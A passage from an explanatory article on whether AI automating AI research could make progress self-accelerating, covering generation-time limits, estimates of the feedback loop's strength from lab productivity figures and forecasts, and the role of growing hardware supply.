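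Even if every generation is shorter than the last, the total time can grow without limit, as it does when generations take one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement over that period is also finite, however large each improvement is.

If no generation can take less than a month, then with *s* = 2 and *g* = 1.5, the first three generations take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the rest take one month each. The first ten take 11.6 months in total instead of 7.5. Once generations take one month each, research productivity doubles every month, which is extremely fast but steady. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. He describes how progress could accelerate as AI takes over the research, continue at a fast but constant rate when generations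 can't get any shorter, and level off as the technology approaches its limits.

Each round of improvement takes at least as long as a training run, but Forethought argues that a laboratory can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten its runs. If training takes two months and becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could finish the next run in a third of that time and still use ten times as much effective computation. It would have a strong reason to do so, because a model that took months to train would be out of date before it was finished.

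Training an AI researcher by reinforcement learning adds a second delay, because each update to the researcher must wait for experiments to finish. If a laboratory had to retrain its researcher on long experiments in each generation, it could not shorten the generations much, even if the researcher needed very few trials.

Ord also warns against drawing long-term conclusions from a few measurements. If AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress is accelerating, but capability would never become infinite if that pattern continued. Finding that *s* exceeds *g* for two or three generations would be evidence of acceleration, but would not show how long it will last. Progress that doesn't keep accelerating can matter just as much in practice. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up again, the field would still make a decade of progress every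 year.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate the strength of the loop from published figures. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They then multiplied three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research, how much the index rises with better algorithms, and how much research effort grows when the index rises. Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1.

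They set the first to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They estimate the second at 6.5 from the link between computation and the index. The third must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. If one point counts as a generation, *g* is about 1.15, and *s* has to be larger.

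To estimate *s*, the paper uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so *s* is about 1.09. With fixed hardware and staff, each point would therefore take about 6% longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

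They think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The figure is also self-reported and covers people's own productivity, which is only part of research effort. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If gains over the same 16 points were that size, each point would add only 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be about three and a half to seven times as strong.

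This is close to the view of Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, who wrote in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam accepts that AI is already improving AI and expects very rapid progress, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion. He relies partly on OpenAI's internal records, which show its models succeeding without help on only 86% of research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. In July, they succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas he extrapolates from benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol can handle tasks of about four hours. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ.

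The average over 16 points could also hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gains have been growing. For instance, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

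Other figures from the laboratories are harder to convert into a value of *s*. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and some of it might be code the company would not have thought worth writing before. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. That figure measures what the company put into research, so it is weak evidence of the results. If progress did not speed up accordingly, the increase would suggest lower returns.

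Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more relevant, because better decisions reduce the number of trials. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made a better decision than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This too is a company's assessment of its own product. The increase suggests that the models' judgement was improving, but it doesn't show how many trials the better decisions saved.

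*s* can also be low when much of the research is automated. Naam notes that Anthropic's models collaborated on or led more than 90% of its research and development tasks but completed none autonomously. If AI makes a laboratory's research four times as fast as it would be without AI, and the next model only matches that, *s* is 1 because the new model added no speed.

Forecasts often conflate automating or speeding up AI research with making its acceleration self-sustaining. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would automate research completely, but progress would still slow down if the difficulty of building successors grew faster than their ability to do research. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and experienced forecasters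 8%, that effective computation would be growing three times as fast by 2029. That could happen without the acceleration sustaining itself. Eth and Davidson think self-sustaining acceleration is at least "decently likely" once AI can do all the research, even with fixed hardware, but they are not confident of it.

### When the hardware grows too

In reality, laboratories keep buying more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If a laboratory's capacity grows at that rate and its trials speed up in proportion, the first three generations in the slower example (*s* = 2 and *g* = 3) take about 2, 2.5 and 2.9 months instead of 2, 3 and 4.5. Their length eventually levels off at about 4.1 months, because the laboratory's computing power grows 1.5 times in that period, which offsets the ratio of *g* to *s*.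 Improvements then arrive at a steady rate, although each takes three times as many trials as the last.

Progress can therefore stay steady even if the compute needed for search grows exponentially, as long as the supply of hardware grows exponentially too. AI could help to provide that hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes loops in which AI improves chip design and eventually chip production, as well as software. These wider loops could accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone, though they take longer. Better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips.

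But a laboratory can't count on such growth forever. Cunningham and colleagues point to limits on electricity and capital, and to political resistance. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. If computing capacity stopped growing, each generation in the slower example would again take 50% longer than the last, going from about 4 months to 6 and then 9.
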